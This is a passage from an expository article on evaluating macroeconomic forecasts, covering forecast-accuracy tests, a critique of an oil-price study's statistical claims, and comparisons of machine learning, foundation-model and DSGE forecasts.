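Letting the coefficients drift helped on six of the seven series, all except industrial production, although the abstract describes the TVP-SVAR as consistently better. Pokou and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian process hybrids had the lowest errors, but describe the margin as often statistically narrow. Their evidence is a two-sample t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the underlying numbers. The mean RMSE was 0.0495 for the copula models and 0.0453 for the Gaussian process hybrids, with a p-value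 of 0.8444. If the two groups had the same average, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 84% of the time. They call this "statistically equivalent predictive accuracy".

### Why the t-test cannot show parity

Recalculating the test from the published RMSEs gives the same t-statistic, 0.198. Each group contains 14 RMSEs, one for each of the seven series with each of the two linear models. They range from about 0.004 for industrial production to about 0.18 for policy uncertainty, with a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.06 in each group. The gap between the two group averages is only 0.0042. Because the test pools all seven series, the variation between them is too large for it to detect such a small difference between models.

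Two further calculations from the table show that the test can detect only large differences. If a learner had halved all the copula models' RMSEs, the p-value would still have been about 0.17, and the cut would have had to reach about 70% to be significant at the 5% level. The test also shows no significant difference between the copula models and the plain VAR and TVP-SVAR (p ≈ 0.74). By this standard, the copula layer would be "equivalent" to no layer, which contradicts the study's finding that it improved the forecasts.

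The natural comparison is within each series, between models with the same linear base. The table allows 14 such pairings for each learner. These counts and averages are calculations from the published RMSEs:

| Learner added to the linear model | Copula model more accurate | Learner more accurate | Tied | Learner's RMSE compared with the copula model's, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0 | 14 | 0 | 8% lower |
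| Neural network | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1% higher |
| Random forest | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2% lower |
| Support vector regression | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3% lower |

The Gaussian process hybrid is ahead in every pairing, by between 2% and 16%. Some of these leads are tiny, and the smallest, on industrial production, is one unit in the last printed digit. The 14 pairings are not independent, because each series appears twice and all cover the same months. Counting each series once, if the two models were equally likely to win each time, one of them would win all seven about 1.6% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence, because an unusual month can affect several series at once.

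The copula model performs about as well as the neural network and slightly worse than the random forest. On Brent, the variable of most interest, all four learners beat it, along with both linear models. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes, which is that the copula model kept up with two or three of the four learners on average and trailed the best one.

### Gains that the added layers should not produce

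The copula layer lowers the RMSE in all 14 cases in the table, by between 6% and 28%, which is puzzling. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes the model considers possible. GARCH and copula layers assume that the errors average zero, so they change how wide the range of outcomes is and how likely joint extremes are, but not the average. A better description of risk should therefore improve forecasts of a range or of the chance of a crash, but have no effect on the RMSE.

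Estimating the linear model and the volatility together could legitimately improve the forecast, because turbulent months would count for less and the coefficients might become more precise. But Pokou and colleagues fitted these layers to the errors of linear models they had already estimated. The gain may instead come from a separate constant or lagged term in the GARCH equations, which would shift the forecast, and not from modelling volatility or joint crashes.

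The estimated copulas also show almost no dependence. A Clayton copula with parameter θ has a rank correlation of θ/(θ + 2) between any two series, which is 0.009 for the VAR's errors (θ = 0.0188) and 0.04 for the TVP-SVAR's (θ = 0.0833). The probability that one series joins another in an extreme fall approaches 2^(−1/θ), or about 0.02% for the larger θ. A layer this close to independence could hardly cut oil forecast errors by a quarter, even if the theory allowed it.

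On Brent, adding the Gaussian process to the VAR lowers the RMSE from 0.0651 to 0.0408, which cuts the squared error by 61%. If that is right, a simple model's past errors explain more than half of the variance of its next monthly error for the price of a heavily traded commodity, whereas the best monthly models of US stock returns explain 1 to 2% of the variance. Such large gains often come from leakage, where information from the test period reaches the model during fitting. Pokou and colleagues state that they kept future information out of the estimation, but this cannot be checked from a table of RMSEs. Until someone reproduces the forecasts, the improvements over the plain VAR deserve some caution, whichever addition produced them.

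A no-change benchmark would have made these numbers easier to judge. The no-change forecast of a monthly change is zero, so its RMSE is roughly the standard deviation of the changes over the same period. For consumer sentiment, the standard deviation was 0.054 over the sample that Pokou and colleagues summarise. The VAR's RMSE was 0.071 and the better copula model's was 0.057, so both may have been less accurate than a no-change forecast. The comparison is only suggestive, because the evaluation months may have been more or less volatile than the rest of the sample.

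Brent's monthly changes had a standard deviation of 0.107 over a sample that includes the collapses of 2008 and 2020, but even the plain VAR's forecast error was only 0.065 in the evaluation months. The period from March 2023 was probably much calmer, so a model designed for joint crashes had few chances to be useful.

### Comparing errors month by month

Pokou and colleagues write in their results section that they will apply two established tests of forecast accuracy, Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White. However, they report only the t-test and list the other two as future research in their conclusion. The version they deposited in the French repository HAL on 26 January 2026 has the same abstract and p-value, and no revision or published reply appears to have followed.

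The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 avoids the pooling problem by staying within one series and comparing the models in each month. For squared errors, the difference in month t is

dₜ = e²₁,ₜ − e²₂,ₜ

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' errors. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

Here n is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of the differences. Suppose one model misses by 5, −3, 8 and 2 percentage points in four months, and another by 4, −3, 6 and 3. The differences in squared error are 9, 0, 28 and −5, and their average is 8, which favours the second model. With a standard correction for small samples, the statistic is 1.10. With four observations, the statistic must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level, so these four months do not show that the second model is better.

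When forecasts look several months ahead, their errors overlap. A surprise in June affects both the forecast made in January for July and the one made in February for August. V must then include the covariances between nearby months, as *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, explains. The small-sample correction, by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, multiplies the statistic by

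√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

where h is the number of months ahead. With 29 forecasts, this factor is 0.98 for one month ahead and 0.60 for twelve. *Forecasting in the Fog* applies the correction with more than 200 forecasts, a sample it describes as modest. With far fewer, the estimate of V for longer horizons can even turn out negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently at sample sizes economists actually use.

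The review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) calls this probably the most common test of differences in accuracy. It recommends running a one-sided test in each direction to show which model is better. For the oil study, a researcher would run the test separately on each of the seven series and report all the results. An overall conclusion would also have to allow for the number of models, because the best of 18 is likely to owe part of its lead to luck. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) describes tests by Halbert White and Peter Hansen that address this problem by comparing many models at once.

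The Diebold–Mariano test has a weakness when economies change. If the copula model is better in crises and the learner is better in calm times, the average difference may be close to zero, and the shift between the two states inflates V. Work by Harvey, an econometrician at the University of Nottingham, shows that when the true difference varies over time, the standard test almost never rejects equal accuracy by mistake in large samples, but it can be less able to detect a real difference.

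### Which model will be better next month

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, address this by replacing the Diebold–Mariano null hypothesis, that two forecasts are equally accurate on average, with the hypothesis that nothing known today helps predict which forecast will be more accurate next time. The researcher chooses a few variables that might help, such as last month's difference in squared errors or a recession indicator, and multiplies the next month's difference by each of them. If the variables don't help predict that difference, all the products average zero.

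For forecasts one month ahead, the researcher computes the statistic by regressing a column of ones on the products, without a constant, and multiplying the R² by the number of forecasts. The test rejects equality at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 3.84 with one variable or 5.99 with two. If it rejects, the researcher can regress the differences on the same variables to get a rule for choosing between the models each month. A central bank might, for instance, use the copula model after volatile months and the learner otherwise.

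Giacomini and White also evaluate the whole forecasting method, including its estimation procedure and the length of history it uses. This makes it possible to compare a model with a larger version of itself, such as the VAR with the VAR plus a learner. If the learner adds nothing, then in a very large sample the two models make identical errors, every dₜ is zero, and the usual theory for the Diebold–Mariano statistic fails. Giacomini and White avoid this problem by limiting the length of the estimation window, so the estimates never become exact. Their results therefore require a rolling window rather than an expanding one.

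The added detail requires more data. In simulations with roughly 130 to 310 forecasts, the test detected a moderate month-to-month pattern in the differences more than half the time. With 29 months, perhaps three or four of them turbulent, it could hardly establish a pattern that depends on turbulence.

### Whether one forecast adds anything to the other

Two forecasts can be equally accurate because they use the same information or because each is missing something the other has. A test of forecast encompassing separates these cases. It asks what weight λ a second forecast would receive in the best combination with the first:

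combined forecast = (1 − λ) × first forecast + λ × second forecast

Rearranging gives e₁ = λ(e₁ − e₂) + v, where v is the combined forecast's error. So λ is the slope in a regression of the first model's errors on the difference between the two models' errors. If λ is zero, the first forecast encompasses the second, meaning that the second adds no useful information. According to *Forecasting*, such tests rest on a few more assumptions than the Diebold–Mariano test but can be preferable in some settings.

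Suppose two models have the same RMSE and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the two forecasts lowers the RMSE by 13%. At a correlation of 0.9 the gain is only 2.5%, because their errors are mostly the same. It would therefore make sense to use both models in the first case, and to choose one on other grounds, such as interpretability, in the second.

When two forecasts are combined, the less accurate one should get a positive weight only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the ratio of the smaller RMSE to the larger. For Brent with the TVP-SVAR, that ratio is 0.0403/0.0465, or 0.87. The copula model and the Gaussian process hybrid both include the same TVP-SVAR forecast, so the correlation between their errors may well be higher than that, and the copula model would then add nothing to the hybrid. The published RMSEs are not enough to check this, because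 calculating the correlation requires the errors for each month.

### What 29 months can detect

The Gaussian process hybrid's perfect record does not prove that it is better, because 29 forecasts are very few. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, measured the problem by simulating pairs of forecasts with the same true accuracy. He recorded how large the ratio of their mean squared errors had to be before chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. For normally distributed errors that are unrelated from one month to the next, the thresholds were:

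| Correlation between the two models' errors | 20 forecasts | 40 forecasts | 80 forecasts | 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |

Correlated errors make differences easier to detect because both models miss the same surprises, which cancel out in the comparison. But even at a correlation of 0.9, one model's squared error must be about 25% lower than the other's, a ratio of about 1.33, for the difference to be detectable with 29 forecasts. In the oil study, Brent is right at this threshold with both linear models. Industrial production exceeds it with the TVP-SVAR, although its RMSEs have only two significant digits. The other 11 pairings fall short. The Gaussian process hybrid's average lead of 8% in RMSE is a squared-error ratio of about 1.19, which would take nearly 80 monthly forecasts,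 or more than six years, to detect.

Ashley concluded that evaluation periods much shorter than 40 observations are unlikely to be adequate. In his example, one model of US wheat consumption had a 19% lower mean squared error than another over 16 quarters, and the improvement appeared significant. But both models had made one very large miss in the same quarter, and without that quarter the improvement was 15% and no longer significant at the 5% level.

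Longer samples do not always solve the problem. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) tested two kinds of neural network with a memory of past inputs on the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The no-change forecast was more accurate than both, but the Diebold–Mariano statistics were only 1.35 and 1.15, so neither difference was significant. The paper attributes the lack of significance to the test's low power and does not conclude that the networks matched the no-change forecast.

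### Testing for equality

A test of equal accuracy assumes that two forecasts are equally accurate and looks for evidence against that, which is scarce in a short sample. Lakens (2017) argues that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. To support a claim of equality, a test has to assume a meaningful difference and look for evidence against it.

An equivalence test does this by starting from the assumption that the models differ by more than some margin. Before seeing the results, the researcher sets the margin at the smallest difference that would matter in practice. In slides on the method for economists, Fitzgerald calls the range inside this margin the region of practical equivalence and says that choosing it is a subjective judgment that depends on the question. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, which must reject both the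 possibility that the first model is worse by more than the margin and the possibility that it is better by more than the margin. Both tests reject at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

A central bank or an energy company might reasonably treat two models as equivalent if their RMSEs differ by less than 5%. Even if the two RMSEs were exactly equal over 29 months, that would not be enough data to establish equivalence. If the models' errors are normal, unrelated from month to month and correlated with each other at 0.9, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the RMSEs would run from about 12% below 1 to 14% above it. Getting the interval within 5% of 1 would take about 216 months of data, or 18 years. With a 3% margin, it would take nearly 50 years.

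Under the same assumptions, the interval for Brent with the TVP-SVAR puts the Gaussian process hybrid's RMSE between 1% and 24% below the copula model's, which is consistent with either a negligible or a very large advantage. For most of the other series, the interval includes both a tie and an advantage of at least 10% for the Gaussian process. So the p-value of 0.84 shows neither that the copula model matched the best learner nor that it fell behind by an amount that matters.

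## Retrospective comparisons on national economic statistics

Twenty-nine months is too short a period to tell good models from lucky ones, but monthly US statistics on prices, jobs and output go back to about 1960. Researchers can therefore test forecasts on several decades of past data, using an expanding or rolling window. Most of these tests use FRED-MD, a free database of more than 100 monthly US series kept by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or its quarterly counterpart, FRED-QD.

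Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, reported one of the best-known results in favour of machine learning. They forecast US inflation from 1990 to 2015 and compared many methods with a no-change forecast, an autoregression and UC-SV, a model that splits inflation into a drifting trend and temporary noise. The random forest did best, with mean squared errors up to about 30% below the simple benchmarks, or roughly 16% in RMSE. Medeiros and colleagues attributed this to both how the forest selects variables and nonlinear links between past conditions and inflation.

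In *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of such gains by comparing many pairs of models that differed in a single feature. Nonlinearity helped most, especially when uncertainty was high, financial markets were under stress or a housing bubble had burst. Machine learning's other tools helped less. The best way to handle a large number of predictors was still the factor model, which economists have used since about 2000 and which condenses many series into a few common movements. If nonlinearity is the main source of the gains, structural models are at a disadvantage, because most SVARs and DSGE models used for forecasting are linear.

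### Shrinkage and nonlinearity in unemployment forecasts

Chi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 130 monthly series to forecast the change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead. They forecast quantiles to capture the whole range of likely outcomes. The 95th percentile, for example, is a level that the change should exceed in only one month in 20. Pinball loss measures the error of a quantile forecast. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for every point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for every point by which it falls short. For the median, both rates are 0.5.

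Chi and colleagues used a neural network with up to two hidden layers of two, four or eight units each and a ridge penalty that shrank its weights. One permitted setting made the whole network linear. They compared more than 11,000 combinations of settings and loss functions on forecasts for 1980 to 1999, kept the best one fixed, and tested it on 2000 to 2024, re-estimating the weights every month.

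To compare so many networks on one scale, they measured complexity by how much a model's fitted values vary over the training data, relative to the same model without any penalty. At 0 the forecast is a constant. At 1 the network fits the training data almost perfectly. The table gives the loss on the test data as a percentage above or below that of the constant forecast, calculated from the published losses:

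| Complexity | Network, median | Linear model, median | Network, 95th percentile | Linear model, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5% | −4% | −17% | −27% |
| 0.2 | −6% | −7% | −29% | −28% |
| 0.5 | +3% | +2% | −21% | −24% |
| 0.8 | +18% | +11% | +16% | +11% |
| 1.0 | +50% | +13% | +30% | +28% |

Without shrinkage, models with 130 predictors forecast worse than a constant, and the unpenalised network's error for the median is 50% larger than the constant's. With the right amount of shrinkage, both models improve on the constant, mostly for large rises in unemployment. The network's best gain is 2.2 standard errors from zero for these large rises, but only 1.2 for the median.

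The linear model did as well as the network at moderate complexity, and its complexity was easier to choose. For the 95th percentile, the best setting on the 1980–1999 data was 0.1 for the network and 0.2 for the linear model. Keeping those settings after 2000 would have gained a forecaster 17% with the network and 28% with the linear model. The two models' forecasts were nearly identical for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production. The loss function made a more visible difference. After the pandemic, forecasts from a model fitted with squared errors became erratic because a few extreme months dominated the fit, while those from a model fitted with pinball loss stayed plausible.

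The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Chi and colleagues gave their linear model all 130 predictors and a carefully chosen penalty, which left less for nonlinearity to add. They also used small networks and averaged their results over 25 years, whereas the gains that Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues found came mostly in times of stress. Nonlinearity helped more in *Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026), which uses a network to estimate trend inflation from 122 indicators. Replacing the network with a linear layer made the trend much noisier and the forecasts of inflation's likely range less accurate. The nonlinear version, re-estimated every month from December 2020 to November 2023, beat UC-SV and the no-change forecast but was only about as accurate as an autoregression.

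### Why trees waste effort on straight lines

An autoregression with four lags often forecasts better than a random forest trained on a large panel of economic data. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) attributes this to the fact that much of what is predictable in economic data is linear, such as the tendency of unemployment to keep moving in the same direction, and a tree can only approximate a line with a series of steps.

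If a relationship is a straight line and its single predictor is spread evenly over its range, a tree with k equal steps captures a share 1 − 1/k² of the line's variation, which is 75% with two steps, 94% with four and 98% with eight. The tree also has to estimate the average for each step. By the k/T rule, eight steps and 250 quarters of data add 3.2% of the noise variance to the expected squared error. A linear model captures all of the line's variation and adds only 0.8%, because it estimates two coefficients. Averaging over many trees reduces these errors but does not remove them.

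LGB+ starts from gradient boosting, which builds small trees in sequence. Each new tree predicts the errors that the earlier ones left, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of that prediction to the forecast. (The name comes from LightGBM, a popular boosting program.) LGB+ lets a straight line compete with the tree in every round:

1. Draw a random subsample of past quarters and compute the current forecast's errors on them.
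2. Fit a shallow tree to those errors.
3. From a random subset of the predictors, take the one most correlated with the errors and fit a straight line on it alone.
4. Scale both candidates down, test them on the quarters left out of the subsample, and add only the better one to the forecast.

A simpler variant skips the contest between candidates and adds one linear update after every block of trees. With about 250 observations, there are so few held-out quarters that the contest can pick the wrong candidate. In both variants, the final forecast is the sum of a linear part and a tree part, so a forecaster can see how much each contributed.

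The hybrids in the oil study instead fit the linear model first and then use a learner to predict its residuals. Goulet Coulombe objects that a linear model fitted first, at full strength, can absorb signal that the learner would have captured better. LGB+ alternates between the two in small steps, and the researcher does not have to decide beforehand which variables enter linearly.

Goulet Coulombe tested the method on eight kinds of artificial data, with six predictors and a known true relationship. These are the shares of variance explained out of sample with 250 observations and a weak signal, where a perfect forecast would score about 0.33:

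| True relationship | Linear regression | Random forest | Plain boosting | LGB+ | Alternating variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Product and logarithm | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half linear, half curved | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Curves plus two linear terms | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Sine and logarithm | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
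| Single bump | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Jumps and U-shapes | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Rapid oscillation | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Linear regression wins or ties in the first four rows, even where the true relationship is partly curved, but explains almost nothing in the last four. The hybrids never win by much or fail badly, which makes them useful to a forecaster who doesn't know which row the economy resembles. Goulet Coulombe writes that LGB+ is the only method to beat regression on the mixed data when the sample is small and the signal weak. In the table, however, regression is slightly ahead in that case, and LGB+ leads, by 0.40 to 0.39, only when the signal is twice as strong. Each figure is an average over just ten simulated datasets, so gaps of 0.01 mean little.

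### Before and after the pandemic

The test on real data used FRED-QD to forecast six quarterly US series: unemployment, GDP growth, consumer price inflation, industrial production, housing starts and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. Goulet Coulombe scored the forecasts over 51 quarters from 2007 to 2019 and then over 13 or 17 quarters ending in early 2025, leaving out the worst of the pandemic. The competitors included TabPFN, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and kernel ridge regression. TabPFN is a foundation model, a large network trained in advance, on artificial tables of data, to forecast without being refitted to new data. In the survey, the Philadelphia Fed collects economists' predictions. Kernel ridge regression uses the same forecasting formula as Gaussian process regression.

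Each cell gives the RMSE relative to a four-lag autoregression, before and after the pandemic. Below 1 is better than the autoregression.

| Target and horizon | Random forest | LGB+ | Kernel ridge | TabPFN | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, 1 quarter | 0.86 / 1.43 | 0.67 / 1.39 | 1.29 / 3.11 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 1.07 / 1.15 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters | 0.90 / 1.45 | 0.87 / 1.56 | 1.30 / 2.00 | 0.72 / 1.08 | 0.91 / 0.49 |
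| GDP growth, 1 quarter | 0.93 / 1.06 | 0.91 / 1.07 | 0.84 / 1.11 | 0.90 / 1.02 | 0.90 / 1.20 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters | 1.00 / 0.65 | 1.04 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.76 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter | 0.96 / 1.18 | 0.90 / 1.03 | 1.03 / 0.94 | 1.02 / 1.16 | 0.86 / 1.59 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters | 0.90 / 1.22 | 0.91 / 1.18 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 1.12 / 1.01 | 0.80 / 1.00 |

Before the pandemic, LGB+ cut the error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead by 33%, the largest gain in the comparison, while plain boosting cut it by 14%. Most of LGB+'s gain came from its linear part. New claims for unemployment benefits come before measured unemployment almost by definition, just as building permits come before housing starts, and a linear function captures both relationships.

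After 2021 the same relationships led to forecasting errors. Falling output of nondurable materials, which had usually come before recessions, pointed to one after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but none came. Building permits, the best predictor of housing starts until 2019, made those forecasts worse. The random forest that won the 2021 inflation study forecast inflation better than the autoregression at every horizon before the pandemic and worse at every horizon afterwards. Pereira notes that machine-learning models can become less accurate when the economy's structure shifts, especially without economic guidance.

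The rankings of TabPFN and the professionals varied widely by target. On inflation, the professionals were the most accurate before the pandemic but the least accurate one and two quarters ahead after it. On unemployment a year ahead, their error after the pandemic was half the autoregression's. On GDP growth after the pandemic, TabPFN was the most accurate of the autoregression's competitors at every horizon, although it beat the autoregression only at four quarters. Across all targets and horizons, the professionals beat the autoregression in 8 of 15 cases both before and after the pandemic, while TabPFN's count fell from 10 of 18 to 6 and the random forest's from 12 to 5. Goulet Coulombe attributes the professionals' steadiness, except on inflation, to judgement and information that had not yet reached the statistics. Nobody publishes the professionals' models, so their record is weak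 evidence about structural forecasting.

In the table, at least one of the eight methods beat the autoregression before the pandemic in 17 of the 18 combinations of target and horizon. The method with the lowest pre-pandemic error in each of those 17 cases later beat the autoregression in only 5. Thirteen to 17 quarters are too few to rank the methods, but they are enough to show that the method with the lowest RMSE in a long replay is a less reliable choice for later forecasts than that RMSE suggests.

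When a study compares many models, chance contributes to the best one's lead. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting*, compared 40 models of China's GDP growth, counting combinations and weighted averages. If all 40 were equally good and chance moved each one's RMSE by a typical 5%, independently of the others, the best would still come out about 11% better than average. In practice the models' errors are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but readers can't tell how much smaller from a table of averages. Consistent with the US evidence, Yang and colleagues found that the machine learning models were more accurate than economists' forecasts in calm periods and often less accurate at turning points, when growth moved outside the range of the training data.

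### Foundation models against Bayesian VARs

Foundation models for time series are the newest machine learning models in these comparisons. Developers train a large neural network on many series, such as electricity demand, web traffic and retail sales, and then use it to forecast new series. Economists have compared these models mainly with Bayesian VARs.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2024; updated August 2026) tested six foundation models on FRED-MD. Only Salesforce's Moirai, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos could compete with an autoregression. These three performed about as well as Bayesian VARs and factor models, or slightly worse. They did very well on a handful of series but occasionally produced an unreasonable forecast, while the econometric models' gains were more stable. Further training on economic data barely helped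 the foundation models.

The most accurate forecasts came from a hybrid described in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models* (Jing, Jang and colleagues, 2026). A foundation model forecasts the errors of the Bayesian VAR, and the final forecast adds these predicted errors to the VAR's forecast. Pokou and colleagues built their oil-price hybrids the same way, but with small learners instead of a foundation model. Carriero and colleagues attribute the gain to the two kinds of model making nearly unrelated errors at short horizons. If two forecasts have the same RMSE and uncorrelated errors, averaging them lowers the RMSE by about 29%.

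Errors that unrelated are odd, however. Two forecasts of the same number both miss whatever nobody could have foreseen. Write the errors as

e₁ = ε + a₁,  e₂ = ε + a₂

where ε is the unforeseeable part, with variance σ², and a₁ and a₂ are the models' own mistakes. Since neither model can know ε in advance, the covariance of the errors is σ² + Cov(a₁, a₂). It can be zero only if the models' own mistakes are as large as the noise and tend to go in opposite directions. One possible explanation is the occasional wild forecast, which adds errors that the VAR does not share. Another is that a foundation model has already seen some of the outcomes, in which case it no longer misses ε. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that several of the models list many of the FRED-MD series in their training data, and that this may also flatter their results since the pandemic.

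One remedy is to test on months after the training data end. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) gave each method 240 months of data, ending in December 2024, for 101 FRED-MD series and had it forecast the next 18 months. The score was the mean absolute error, scaled by the typical error of a naive forecast. AutoARIMA, a program that picks a simple linear model for each series, came first. It also came first on the months from November 2025, with a score of 0.722, while Google's TimesFM-3 scored 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks. A few series accounted for much of TimesFM-3's poor score. For example, it forecast that short-term interest rates would keep falling after the 2024 cuts, by far more than they did. Eighteen months is again a short test, and because all 101 series cover the same months, they provide much less evidence than 101 independent trials would.

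Jing and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested using a foundation model to forecast a factor model's errors on daily supply-chain data. This hybrid worked best where they had tuned the factor model carefully. Where they had not, it tended to inherit the factor model's mistakes, and giving the foundation model the factors as extra inputs and having it forecast the series directly often worked better. Economists have tuned Bayesian VARs of US data for decades, which may be why the hybrid did well there.

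### Revised data

Replays also tend to use data that no forecaster had at the time. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks and then revise it repeatedly. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, cite research that found an average revision of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. If a model multiplies last quarter's growth by 0.3, a one-point revision shifts its forecast by 0.3 points. They also cite research showing that economic variables predict bond returns much less well when the original figures replace the revised data. Revisions probably affect a learner with 130 inputs more than an autoregression of inflation, because consumer prices are revised little.

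Researchers usually acknowledge that they use revised data and proceed anyway. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) labels its worked example a revised-data exercise. LGB+ shifts 37 slowly published series forward by a quarter, which accounts for publication delays but not revisions. Revised data favours the models in comparisons with surveyed professional forecasters, who had only the figures published at the time.

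MACROCAST is designed to avoid distortions from later data revisions and memorised outcomes. Carriero and colleagues trained a small network of about one million parameters on roughly ten million artificial series, so its training data contained no real outcomes. For each past month, they then estimated Bayesian VARs, factor models and simple linear models on the figures published by that date, and continued training the network for nine minutes on new series simulated from those models. In a retrospective test that used only the data available at each date, MACROCAST beat a one-lag autoregression for about 80% of series-horizon combinations, and for 86% one month ahead. It also outperformed the Bayesian VAR and the factor model, and matched or surpassed Chronos-2, the strongest general foundation model in their comparison.

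This is the best evidence so far that a flexible learner can beat a good linear model on economic data without leakage of future data. The learner still relied on econometrics, because the models it beat had generated much of its training data. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) instead takes its simulated data from a DSGE model. Other results also favor flexible learners but do not rule out leakage. Carriero and colleagues report that Guerron-Quintana and colleagues (2026) found Chronos-2 more accurate than Bayesian VARs on average, especially in crises. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that their model, *BISTRO*, predicted how long the 2021 inflation surge would last, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the average.

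### Which structural models took part

Autoregressions, factor models and Bayesian VARs are statistical models that do not identify structural shocks. The results against foundation models still apply to SVARs, because identifying assumptions do not change an ordinary forecast. An SVAR with well-chosen shrinkage would have forecast about as well as the best early foundation models, or slightly better, but worse than MACROCAST.

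The results do not carry over to DSGE models, where economic theory restricts the coefficients and so changes the forecast. The retrospective comparisons largely omit these models, and the evidence on them comes mostly from central banks' own forecasting records. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) did add structure to machine learning models. It used a method from physics that constrains a model with equations for how a system changes over time, and applied it to macroeconomic data. The added equations did not improve the forecasts and often made them worse than those of a simple linear model. However, these equations were rules of thumb, not derived from economic theory, and were apparently too inaccurate to help.

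## Forecasts made in real time by central banks and professionals

Even a replay that uses only the figures published at each date benefits from hindsight, because the researcher who designs it already knows how events turned out. An economist who built a model in 2015 to replay the years before 2008 would probably include credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, because the financial crisis had shown that they matter. Forecasters in 2006 had much less reason to include them. A forecast published in advance avoids this problem, because the forecaster has to choose the equations, variables and settings before the outcome occurs and cannot quietly drop a method that turns out badly.

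Real-time forecasters also work with incomplete data. In mid-February, a US forecaster has a first estimate of output for the fourth quarter, figures on prices and jobs for January, and no official figure for output in the current quarter. Professionals fill the gap with monthly and weekly data, a practice called nowcasting, while a standard quarterly DSGE model uses no data after the last complete quarter. This difference matters even for forecasts a year ahead, because annual inflation is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates. If the errors for the four quarters are equally large and independent, a forecaster who knows the first quarter has an RMSE 13% lower than one who knows none (√0.75 ≈ 0.87).

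Live records have drawbacks too, because nobody can extend them backwards or rerun them with a different setting. Forecasting teams also change their models over time, so a ten-year record usually reflects the performance of a team and several successive models.

### DSGE models against VARs and Federal Reserve staff

DSGE models are the most fully structural models that central banks use for forecasting, and Frank Smets and Raf Wouters did much to establish them in that role. Their 2007 paper *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* estimated a DSGE model on seven quarterly US series, including output, inflation, wages and the interest rate. The model's out-of-sample forecasts were about as accurate as those of Bayesian VARs up to a year ahead, and more accurate at two and three years.

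The theory of estimation variance suggests that the DSGE model's advantage should grow with the horizon. A VAR with seven variables and four lags has 203 coefficients, while the DSGE model has a few dozen parameters. A forecast three years ahead applies the VAR's coefficients twelve times, so small errors in them compound. Suppose that 90% of a disturbance survives from one quarter to the next, but the estimate is 95%. After one quarter the forecast is off by 5% of the disturbance. After twelve quarters the forecast has 54% of it remaining, when the correct figure is 28%.

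Smets and Wouters, however, used revised data and chose their model's features after seeing the period on which they tested it. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, ran a harder test using the data available at each forecast date. They compared a DSGE model with a Bayesian VAR and with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepared for policymakers partly by judgement. The DSGE model's forecasts were comparable or better.

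But they also asked whether any of these forecasts was good in absolute terms. One way to find out is to regress outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

When outcomes are regressed on forecasts, a useful forecast should give an intercept (a) close to 0, a slope (b) close to 1 and an R² well above zero. The DSGE model forecast inflation and GDP growth very poorly by absolute standards, and the VAR and the Fed's staff did equally poorly.

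### Why good policy makes inflation hard to forecast

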